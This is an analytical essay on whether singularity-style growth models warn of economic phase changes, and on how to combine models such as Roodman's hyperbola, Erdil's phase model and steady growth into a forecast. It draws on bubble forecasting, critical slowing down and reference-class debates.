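In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) doubt that the singularity date gives any warning. Limits such as scarce resources slow growth, but the fitted equation doesn't include any, so they conclude that the date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". This seems right for a curve fitted only to past growth, because the same curve would fit an economy about to run out of resources and one with centuries of room to grow. They also consider it a coincidence that one fitted date, 2005, fell close to the 2008 financial crisis.

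Bellina and colleagues add that real growth happens in steps, and that a model with steps never reaches infinity. Roodman makes a similar point about the time people need to adopt inventions. A small example shows the effect of such lags. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 5% a year and its growth rate is proportional to its size (B = 1). If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after 20 years. Now suppose inventions take two years to spread, so growth over each two-year step depends on the economy's size at the start of the step. After 20 years the economy is only six times its original size, and the singularity date passes without any special event. The explosion comes later, with the economy reaching 58 times its original size after 26 years and about 16,000 times after 30.

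Roodman's other way of avoiding infinity is depletion. He added natural resources to his simulated economy as a fifth input, which sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. At first the stock grows, which brings the takeoff forward by a thousand years. The takeoff then consumes resources much faster than sunlight can replace them, so the stock plunges and output collapses with it.

Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the people in his simulation can't change their behavior, for example by switching to cleaner energy. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce thousands of years of accelerating growth without predicting that growth will continue forever. The obvious thing to monitor for a warning is the stock of resources, but it starts to plunge only once the takeoff is under way.

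### Dating the end of financial bubbles

Researchers can't rerun world history, but markets produce bubbles often enough to test whether a singularity date predicts a change of regime. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, use a formula known as the log-periodic power law. With P for the price of an asset and T for the critical date, one can write it as

log P = a − b(T − t)^m + c(T − t)^m · cos(ω·log(T − t) + φ)

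The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from past prices. When m is between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at T but its growth rate becomes infinite. The cosine adds swings that get shorter as T approaches. If ω is 6.3, for example, successive peaks might come 270, 100 and 37 days before T. The theory behind the formula is that traders imitate each other, so a rising price attracts buyers who push it up even faster. The bubble ends around T, when the price crashes or levels off.

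Johansen and Sornette listed many crashes that fit this pattern, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2000. But they fitted the formula after the crashes, and it is easy to find a pattern in cases already known to have ended badly.

The Financial Bubble Experiment, launched at ETH Zurich in November 2009, was an attempt to avoid this problem. Each week the researchers scanned thousands of price series and fitted the formula to many overlapping periods. They picked the assets with the clearest pattern and recorded a range of likely end dates for each in a document. At first they published only the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. They released the document about six months later, so they could not alter a forecast or hide a failure.

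The first round covered four assets. A Brazilian share index and gold changed course within the predicted dates. A corporate bond index did so just before the researchers published, and cotton had not clearly changed course by the end. Even the successes depend on what counts as the end of a bubble. Gold soon started rising again, and less than two years later it was more than 50% above its 2009 peak.

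In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave end dates for 25 of them. They gave their top score to at least 15 of these dates and their lowest to at least three.

This record is weaker than it looks because about 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data. Share indexes in London, Hong Kong and Mumbai fell at the same time as copper, corn and sugar, so the result is closer to one success than to 20. The dates were also easy to hit. In 23 of the 25 cases, the wider range of dates had already begun by the last day of data. The forecast was in effect that the bubble would end now or, in most cases, within about two months.

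Woodard and colleagues call their scores "somewhat subjective". They had not defined success in advance, and one of their measures was how well their own formula still fitted the price. They gave cotton the top score for a window of 8 to 15 November 2010. Cotton's price fell sharply that month, but then climbed to a much higher peak in March 2011, before they announced the results.

The experiment mainly lacked a comparison group. Other assets had risen steeply without fitting the formula, and many of them presumably fell in the same week. Unless we know how often those assets had a correction within the same windows, we can't tell whether the method did better than chance.

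The experiment also aimed to forecast moderate corrections rather than great crashes. Sornette and colleagues explain that great crashes happen only once or twice a decade, too rarely to test forecasts of them within an academic career. Transitions in world output are rarer still, with two known in the entire record. The bubble forecasts typically looked a few weeks ahead using up to three years of prices, while Johansen and Sornette looked fifty years ahead using a short list of population estimates. So even a clear success with bubbles would have only weakly supported the date of 2052.

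### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a warning sign called critical slowing down, which doesn't depend on the shape of a growth curve. As a stable system nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it after a disturbance get weaker, so it recovers more slowly.

Suppose x is a system's distance from equilibrium. Each year the system keeps a fraction r of the previous year's distance and receives a new random shock:

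x next year = r · x this year + shock

The closer r is to 1, the slower the recovery. The correlation between x in one year and x in the next, or autocorrelation, equals r. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − r². If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x nearly quadruples, even if the shocks stay the same size. An observer can therefore look for fluctuations that become larger and last longer.

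Lei Dai, Jeff Gore and colleagues found this pattern in yeast in 2012. The yeast broke down sugar outside their cells and shared the product, so a population that was too sparse couldn't feed itself. The researchers diluted the cultures every day and let them regrow. In the cultures they diluted more heavily, which were closer to collapse, population density fluctuated more and the fluctuations lasted longer. The researchers could grow many identical cultures and find the tipping point by experiment, neither of which is possible with the world economy.

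Outside the laboratory, false alarms are a serious problem. Even with no tipping point nearby, variance also rises when shocks get larger, and autocorrelation rises when shocks last longer. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that studying only systems known to have collapsed makes the problem look smaller than it is. In their simulations of systems that collapsed purely by chance, the usual indicators gave a warning before the collapse more often than they should have.

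Even a good indicator's alarms are often false when the event is rare. Suppose an indicator gives an alarm before 80% of phase changes, but also in 20% of periods without one. If the chance of a phase change within the next doubling is 7%, as in Erdil's estimate, an alarm raises that chance only to 23%.

Economic data are also too sparse for this method. Suppose we compare yearly growth rates in two 35-year periods, and the true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The standard error of the measured difference would be about 0.19, almost as large as the rise. Rising variance would also be ambiguous, because in Roodman's model growth becomes more volatile as the economy gets larger, even if the law of growth never changes.

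More fundamentally, a new growth phase needn't involve any loss of stability. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, the old economy carries on as before while a new one outgrows it, so recovery from shocks never slows. Critical slowing down is more promising as a warning of collapse, for example in a fishery or a water supply under the kind of pressure Roodman simulated.

### How much notice earlier transitions gave

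Erdil infers from the arrival of farming and of industry that people can see a transition coming only when it is less than half a doubling time away. World output now doubles about every 20 years, so we should expect less than a decade of notice. He concludes that the lack of signs today should not affect our estimate of the chance of a phase change in the next century. He points out that industry was not growing especially fast in 1400, and that it would have been hard to guess then that it would dominate the next phase.

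His conclusion is reasonable for the century as a whole, but not for the next few years. If signs usually appear several years ahead, their absence now makes a phase change next year less likely.

Two cases also give very little support to the figure of half a doubling. In Hanson's preferred fit, the switch to industry was far slower, relative to the previous doubling time, than the switch to farming. With a 20-year doubling time, the next transition would take about nine and a half years if it matched the switch to industry and eleven weeks if it matched the switch to farming. Even if the next transition is drawn from the same distribution as the first two, it has a one-in-three chance of being the slowest of the three by this measure. These figures measure how long the transitions took, and nobody knows what people at the time could have noticed beforehand.

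Even with good statistics, economists might have misjudged the transition to industry. World output grew about three times as fast in the sixteenth century as in Hanson's farming phase, so an economist in 1600 with Roodman's data might have announced a new growth phase. Growth was slow in the seventeenth century, so an economist in 1700 would probably have retracted the announcement, just before growth rose for good.

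How much warning we get probably also depends on how much faster the new phase grows. Suppose a new kind of production grows at a steady rate alongside the old economy, and we start watching when it makes up 1% of output. To reach half of output, it has to grow 99-fold relative to the old economy, which is 6.6 doublings. If the new production doubles k times as fast as the old economy, this takes 6.6/(k − 1) old doubling times. The table gives the results for an old doubling time of 20 years.

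| Speed-up | New doubling time | Time from 1% to half of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | 4 years | 33 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 15 years |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 150-fold | 7 weeks | 11 months |

By this calculation, the half a doubling of notice that Erdil expects corresponds to a speed-up of about 14-fold. A smaller speed-up would give more notice, and one as large as those in Hanson's fit, both over a hundredfold, would give far less.

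Growth can also look steady until shortly before an explosion even if no new sector appears and the law of growth stays the same. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) models inventions as combinations of existing items. Any set of existing items can give rise to a new one, but larger sets are less likely to. In the paper's example, which starts with 10 items, the number of items becomes infinite after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

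By their formula, growth from 10 to 100 items takes about 195 of those 242 units, and over that time the growth rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.7% per unit. Growth from 100 to 300 items takes another 41 or so, and all growth beyond 300 happens in the last five. An observer who counted 100 items would have seen a long history of nearly steady growth and a current doubling time of 41 units, but the explosion would be, on average, only 47 units away.

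### Watching a small, fast-growing sector

Total output is a poor early warning of a phase change. If growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, it takes roughly nine years of data to be reasonably confident that average growth has risen by one point. Erdil expects us to get about that much notice.

Christiano suggests that apparent jumps in growth happen when a small part of the world outgrows the rest. For farming, he divides food into what people find and what they farm. While farmed food is a small share of the total, its faster growth hardly affects total food production, which speeds up only when that share becomes large.

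He applies the same reasoning to an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth. One to two years later, its share has roughly doubled and it adds about ten points.

A sector's contribution to growth is its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate, so we can also calculate this contribution before the sector reaches 10% of output. In the table, the sector starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every two years, while the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year.

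| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 14% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 17% |

For the first twelve years, total growth stays well within the range of world growth since 1950, but someone who tracked the sector itself could have seen the phase change coming throughout. If the sector doubled every year instead, the same changes would take about half as long.

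But many small industries grow this fast for a while, and nearly all level off before they make up much of the economy. Rapid growth at 0.1% of output is therefore very weak evidence of a phase change. The evidence is stronger if the sector keeps up its pace after passing 1%, and stronger still at 4%, but by then much of the warning time has passed.

A forecaster also has to measure the sector by its share of output value, not by the quantity it produces. Computing power grew exponentially for decades without a comparable effect on GWP, because its price fell almost as fast as its quantity rose. AI is the obvious sector to watch now. If its revenue kept tripling every year, it would grow from 0.1% to 10% of world output in less than five years.

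The bubble researchers' experience suggests fixing the test in advance. For example, a forecaster could treat any sector as a warning if it exceeds 1% of world output and still doubles at least every two years. Economic historians could then count how many past industries would have passed this test and how many of those went on to transform the economy. A sector that just passed the test would take about seven and a half years to reach 10% of world output, and one that started at 1% but doubled every year would take about three and a half.

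## Combining the models into one forecast

World growth passes 10% a year around 2030 on Roodman's central curve. Erdil's phase model gives a 14% chance that the present phase ends within two doublings, or about 40 years. Extending the trend of recent decades gives growth of about 3% a year throughout. All three forecasts extend a past record without using details specific to the present, so any of them could be called the outside view, and the label doesn't help anyone choose between them.

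Roodman gives much the same warning in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He advises against treating inside and outside views as strictly separate, or even as two ends of a scale. He points out that the hyperbola and Hanson's sum of exponentials are arguably both outside views, and that a forecast based on the growth of bacteria might be one too. He would rather learn from every perspective.

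### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, calls disputes of this kind "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. His example is the claim that AI able to improve itself could transform the world. One commenter grouped this claim with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrivals of brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted a growth mode that doubles output every week or two. If Yudkowsky had to pick a class, he would pick the origin of life and the divide between evolution's designs and human ones, and expect an even larger change. Each of the three has a reference class that supports their forecast, but none can show that theirs is the right one.

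Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this in 2005. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that no such cases exist for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that looser comparisons are useful too, such as collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how soon. The reply in the same thread was that a forecaster who has to make up a reference class can't call the result an outside view.

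Yudkowsky accepts the method where past cases closely resemble the new one. In one study he cites, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. The students also told researchers that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline, so a forecast based on that answer would have been exactly right. Yudkowsky later proposed that such a forecast is more than an analogy only if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other.

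World growth in 2027 passes this test when grouped with the growth rates of the past few decades, which are fairly similar, so 3% is a strong forecast for that year. It is a weaker forecast for 2060, when population will probably be growing much more slowly and AI may be doing a large share of the work. Hanson's class passes the test too easily. The arrivals of farming and industry differ so much from each other that almost any third transition would fit the class, so the class provides little information about what the third transition would be like.

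Hanson objected that his case had never rested on that one projection. He sees the difference between outside and inside views as a matter of degree. Outside views use surface features of widely known value, while inside views use longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing how reliable each set of concepts has been. This is a good test, and it favors steady growth over the hyperbola for short forecasts, because the hyperbola has done so badly since 1960. It doesn't settle a forecast for 40 years ahead, because none of the approaches has much of a record that far ahead.

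Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, would drop the term "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he says that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He found people also using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He worries that people trust these other methods because experiments supported forecasting from reference classes.

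More exact terms help distinguish the methods used to forecast growth. Roodman extrapolates a trend, and people who extend recent growth do the same from a much shorter record. Erdil uses a reference class with two completed cases. Someone who rejects the hyperbola only because it ends in infinity is using what Kokotajlo calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, though there are better reasons to reject the hyperbola.

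Some readers thought a ban went too far, since it is still useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Readers in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment* approvingly quote a milder remedy, which is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That is probably enough, because it reminds people that somebody chose which record to use.

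### What forecasting competitions show

Researchers have tested ways of extending a trend on many thousands of series. One of the most successful is exponential smoothing. It estimates a series' current level and trend from past values, giving recent values more weight, and then extends them. In the damped version, the trend tapers off with distance:

forecast h years ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

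where φ is a number between 0 and 1. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a paper on retail forecasting, calls the damped version very robust and hard to outperform.

Suppose world growth is 3% a year and has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a year. Without damping, the growth forecast for 40 years ahead is 7%. With φ at 0.9, the terms in the bracket add up to about 8.9 instead of 40, and the forecast is 3.9%. A hyperbola instead makes the growth rate rise by more each year than the year before.

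The best-known tests of forecasting methods are the competitions organized by Spyros Makridakis. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), simple methods such as exponential smoothing did at least as well as more complex ones in the first and third competitions, M and M3. In M4, which included 100,000 series according to *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), five of the top six entries combined several forecasts.

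These results are a reason to distrust any trend extended at full strength, but they don't transfer easily to GWP. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) lists a horizon of only one to six years for the yearly series in M3. At recent growth rates, six years is less than a third of the time world output takes to double. The competitions also provide little evidence about hyperbolas. As *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) notes, the smoothing models in current use have linear or exponential trends, and only damping produces anything in between. None of these trends reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does.

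### Forecasting across a break

Damping guards against a trend that fades. If the law of growth has changed abruptly, a forecaster can instead fit the model only to data from after the break.

Suppose average growth drops from 5% to 3.5%, and yearly growth typically varies by 1.5 points around its average. Four years later, a forecaster who averages only the years since the drop will typically miss the new average by 0.75 points. A forecaster who averages the last 40 years has a random error of only about 0.24 points, but the estimate is also 1.35 points too high because 36 of those years came before the drop. The four-year average is clearly better in this case, but if growth had never dropped, its error would have been about three times that of the 40-year average. So the forecaster has to judge whether a break has happened, often before there is enough data to tell.

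With GWP, that judgment determines whether the forecast has a singularity date. Roodman's estimate of B over the full record is 0.55, but the slowdown since the 1960s, taken alone, implies a B of roughly −0.15. When B is negative, the growth rate keeps falling, so the curve never reaches a singularity.

Knowing what drives a trend can help when the data are not enough. The comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describe one such case in detail, the clock speed of computer chips. Clock speeds rose for decades until about 2004, when current leaking through ever smaller transistors made further increases impractical. Engineers had described one kind of leakage in 1974, and a 1995 paper predicted that leakage would stay manageable until 2004. The industry's 2001 roadmap warned that chipmakers might run out of known solutions as early as 2003. Yet the editions from 2001 to 2005 still listed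 clock speeds that turned out far too high, and only the 2007 edition cut them sharply.

The roadmap presented these figures as targets rather than predictions, and the commenter found people who had said the trend might end, but nobody who had said outright that it would. Someone could have found a way around the leakage. Still, a forecaster in 2001 would have learned much more from the physics of transistors than from a curve fitted to past speeds about when the trend might break.

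### Averaging models

Combining forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is 29% smaller. The gain shrinks when the errors are correlated, as they are for models of long-run growth, which rely on many of the same guesses about early population.

A forecaster can combine growth models by averaging probabilities, since every model implies some probability that growth will pass a given rate by a given year. Averaging singularity dates doesn't work if one model gives 2047 and another has no singularity, and averaging projected GWP doesn't work once one of the projections is infinite.

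The standard method is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. In a 2011 paper discussed in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Monteith and colleagues argued that this often does worse in practice than cruder ways of combining models because it assumes exactly one of the models is right. If none is, the weights shift toward the single closest model, even when a mixture of several would be closer. Monteith and colleagues got better results by assigning probabilities to mixtures of models instead.

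A mixture of hyperbolic and steady growth is quite plausible for GWP. Growth could be hyperbolic whenever output adds to the supply of labor, and roughly steady when it doesn't. Neither curve would then be correct for the whole record, and more data would not fix that.

### Four ways to weigh the evidence

Erdil multiplies the odds from past phases by the strength of the present evidence, rather than averaging forecasts. Holden Karnofsky summarized a forecast that compared the computing power of AI systems with that of the human brain, and gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2055 and an 80% chance by 2100. Erdil therefore thought that dates like these described what the evidence pointed to but left out how rare phase changes are. His approach works well if a forecaster can separate the evidence from the rarity. But a published AI forecast may already include some allowance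 for rarity, and multiplying it by a low prior would then count that rarity twice.

Davidson instead asks where each model's assumptions hold. Because the demographic transition broke the link from output to labor, by default he trusts models in which growth slows. He would return to the hyperbolic model only if something such as advanced AI restored that link.

In a separate post, he adds that the hyperbola is aggressive even as pure extrapolation, because its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. The recent rate in the richest economies is 2%. Growth must double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. The model therefore starts halfway to explosive growth and skips the half that would take longer. When Davidson started the model from 3.5% instead, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later.

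Davidson also rejects the argument that powerful AI must arrive soon because the long-run trend implies 30% growth soon and only AI could cause it. The hyperbola assumes the link from output to labor, so a forecaster has to estimate when AI will arrive by other means. Davidson put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 20% in one report, while a colleague's draft put it at 80%. Overall, he judged there was at least a 10% chance that AI drives explosive growth this century. Those figures date from 2021, and later progress should change the estimated chance of human-level AI more than any other input.

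Roodman is more interested in the tail than in a central forecast. He calls his view of growth "black swan-style" because even a tiny weight on the hyperbola makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a conventional forecast allows. For example, a conventional forecast of 2.5% growth a year multiplies output by 2.7 in 40 years. Adding a 1% chance of a thousandfold increase to that forecast barely changes the median but raises the expected multiple to 12.7.

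In Roodman's model the increase is infinite, so giving the model any positive weight makes the expected value of the combined forecast infinite too. He presents this as a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, and it is one, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide how seriously, because weights of 1% and 30% give the same infinite expectation. To compare the two weights, a forecaster has to use the probability of reaching some finite level.

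Paul Christiano makes the weakest claim of the four. He thinks acceleration in growth is somewhat random, with a significant chance of it during each doubling of output, and that decades of slowing growth have also made stagnation more likely. His conclusion from history is "maybe, maybe not", and he told Garfinkel that he would still hold it if he lost every point of their dispute. He thinks even this conclusion should greatly change the expectations of anyone who had assumed that the future would resemble the recent past. It also leads him to dismiss the argument that this century can't be the most important one because most centuries aren't. For anything more precise, he looks at what is happening in technology.

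Christiano's claim is the easiest to defend because it holds despite most of the problems with the data. But someone deciding how much to prepare for explosive growth needs a probability, and his claim is consistent with both 5% and 50%. Davidson's approach seems the best way to narrow that range, because it turns a dispute about curves into questions that present evidence can help answer: whether AI can replace most human labor, and how fast growth would then rise.

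### A worked example

Suppose we want to forecast whether world growth will average more than 10% a year over some ten-year period that begins within the next 40 years. Using a ten-year average avoids counting a rebound from a recession. A simple forecast is a weighted sum of the models' results.

The chance of growth above 10% is about 1% under steady growth, since Erdil thought it was no more likely than that without a phase change. Under the phase model, the chance is 14%, his estimate for a new phase over two doublings. He treated sustained growth above 10% as roughly equivalent to a new phase because he thought a new phase would almost certainly be at least three times as fast as the present one. Under the hyperbola, 98% is a reasonable round figure, since Roodman's model puts most explosion dates between 2039 and 2059, and growth passes 10% about 18 years before the explosion.

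With illustrative weights of 60% on steady growth, 30% on phases and 10% on the hyperbola, the forecast is

0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 14% + 0.10 × 98% = 0.6% + 4.2% + 9.8% ≈ 15%

Two-thirds of the total comes from the model with the smallest weight. Changing the other inputs has much less effect. For example, different assumptions about phases could put Erdil's 14% between 5% and 30%, but the total would only range from 12% to 19%.

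The next table varies the weight on the hyperbola and keeps the other two models in the same 2-to-1 proportion. Its last column uses a version of the hyperbola that starts from recent growth instead of the level of GWP. World output has grown by about 3.1% a year since 2019 at purchasing power parity. With B at 0.55, a curve starting at that rate passes 10% growth in roughly 40 years and reaches its singularity in about 59. Starting from recent growth lowers the hyperbola's chance of passing 10% in time from 98% to close to 50%.

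| Weight on the hyperbola | Forecast, starting from the level of GWP | Forecast, starting from recent growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 52% | 28% |

In the middle column, each percentage point of weight on the hyperbola adds almost one percentage point to the forecast. If two people agree about everything else, but one gives the hyperbola a weight of 1% and the other 30%, their forecasts would be 6% and 33%. The exact chance of an explosion within Roodman's model affects the forecast much less.

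Evidence can at least discipline the weight. Suppose someone gave the hyperbola 30% in 2019. Growth as slow as the world has had since then had about a 15% chance under Roodman's model. If it had a 50% chance under the alternatives, the weight should have fallen to

(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 11%

A fairly enthusiastic believer in the hyperbola, who gave it a weight of about 30% in 2019, should now give it roughly 10%. Anyone still at 30% either started near 60% or has a reason to disregard the slow years since then. Someone who started at 30% much earlier should probably be well below 10%, because the hyperbola also predicted too much growth in the decades before 2019.

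Kokotajlo would object to this way of forecasting. He criticizes people who average an outside-view estimate with an inside-view estimate using weights chosen by intuition. By his summary, Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters, advises splitting a question into parts, looking for a base rate for each, adjusting cautiously, and repeating the exercise from other angles before combining the results.

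The objection applies here because the 60%, 30% and 10% are intuitions. The calculation also assumes that one model stays right for the whole 40 years, the assumption that Monteith and colleagues blamed for the poor results of model averaging.

Splitting the question along Davidson's lines partly avoids both problems. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI can replace most human labor early enough to matter within the 40 years, and a 50% chance that growth would then exceed 10%. Multiplying these gives 20%, and other causes add a point or so. These inputs are no more certain than the weights, but the forecaster can check them against AI progress, investment and the share of work that firms automate. If the first probability were 80%, the forecast would rise to about 40%.

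AI is the most likely cause of a new phase and also the most likely way for hyperbolic growth to resume, so the 15% and the 20% cover many of the same futures. Adding them would count those futures twice, and the 20% isn't independent confirmation of the 15%.

### Judging someone else's extrapolation

Readers can use these questions to find most of the weak points in a published forecast of explosive growth. Most of the questions apply equally to a forecast of steady growth.

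- **What exactly is the forecast?** A growth rate over a stated period is something people can check. A singularity date is not.
- **Which data went into it?** The forecaster should say whether the series measures population or output, and show results for several start and end dates.
- **Does the curve match growth today?** If it implies 7% a year while the economy grows at 3%, ask for a version that starts from 3%.
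- **What does the margin of error cover?** It may include only errors in the estimated parameters, and leave out random shocks and the chance that the law has stopped holding.
- **How did the method do on later data?** A predicted date that moves back by nearly a year with each new year of data is a bad sign.
- **What causes the trend, and does that cause still operate?** If it has stopped, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of when something will replace it.
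- **Who chose the reference class, and what would a critic choose?** A conclusion that holds under only one class depends mostly on that choice.
- **How much weight does each model get?** Set the weight on the most extreme model to 1% and then to 30%. If the conclusion changes, the forecaster has to defend that weight.
- **Has any evidence counted twice?** Progress in AI, for instance, may already have raised the weight on the hyperbola before the forecaster uses it to raise the chance of a new phase.
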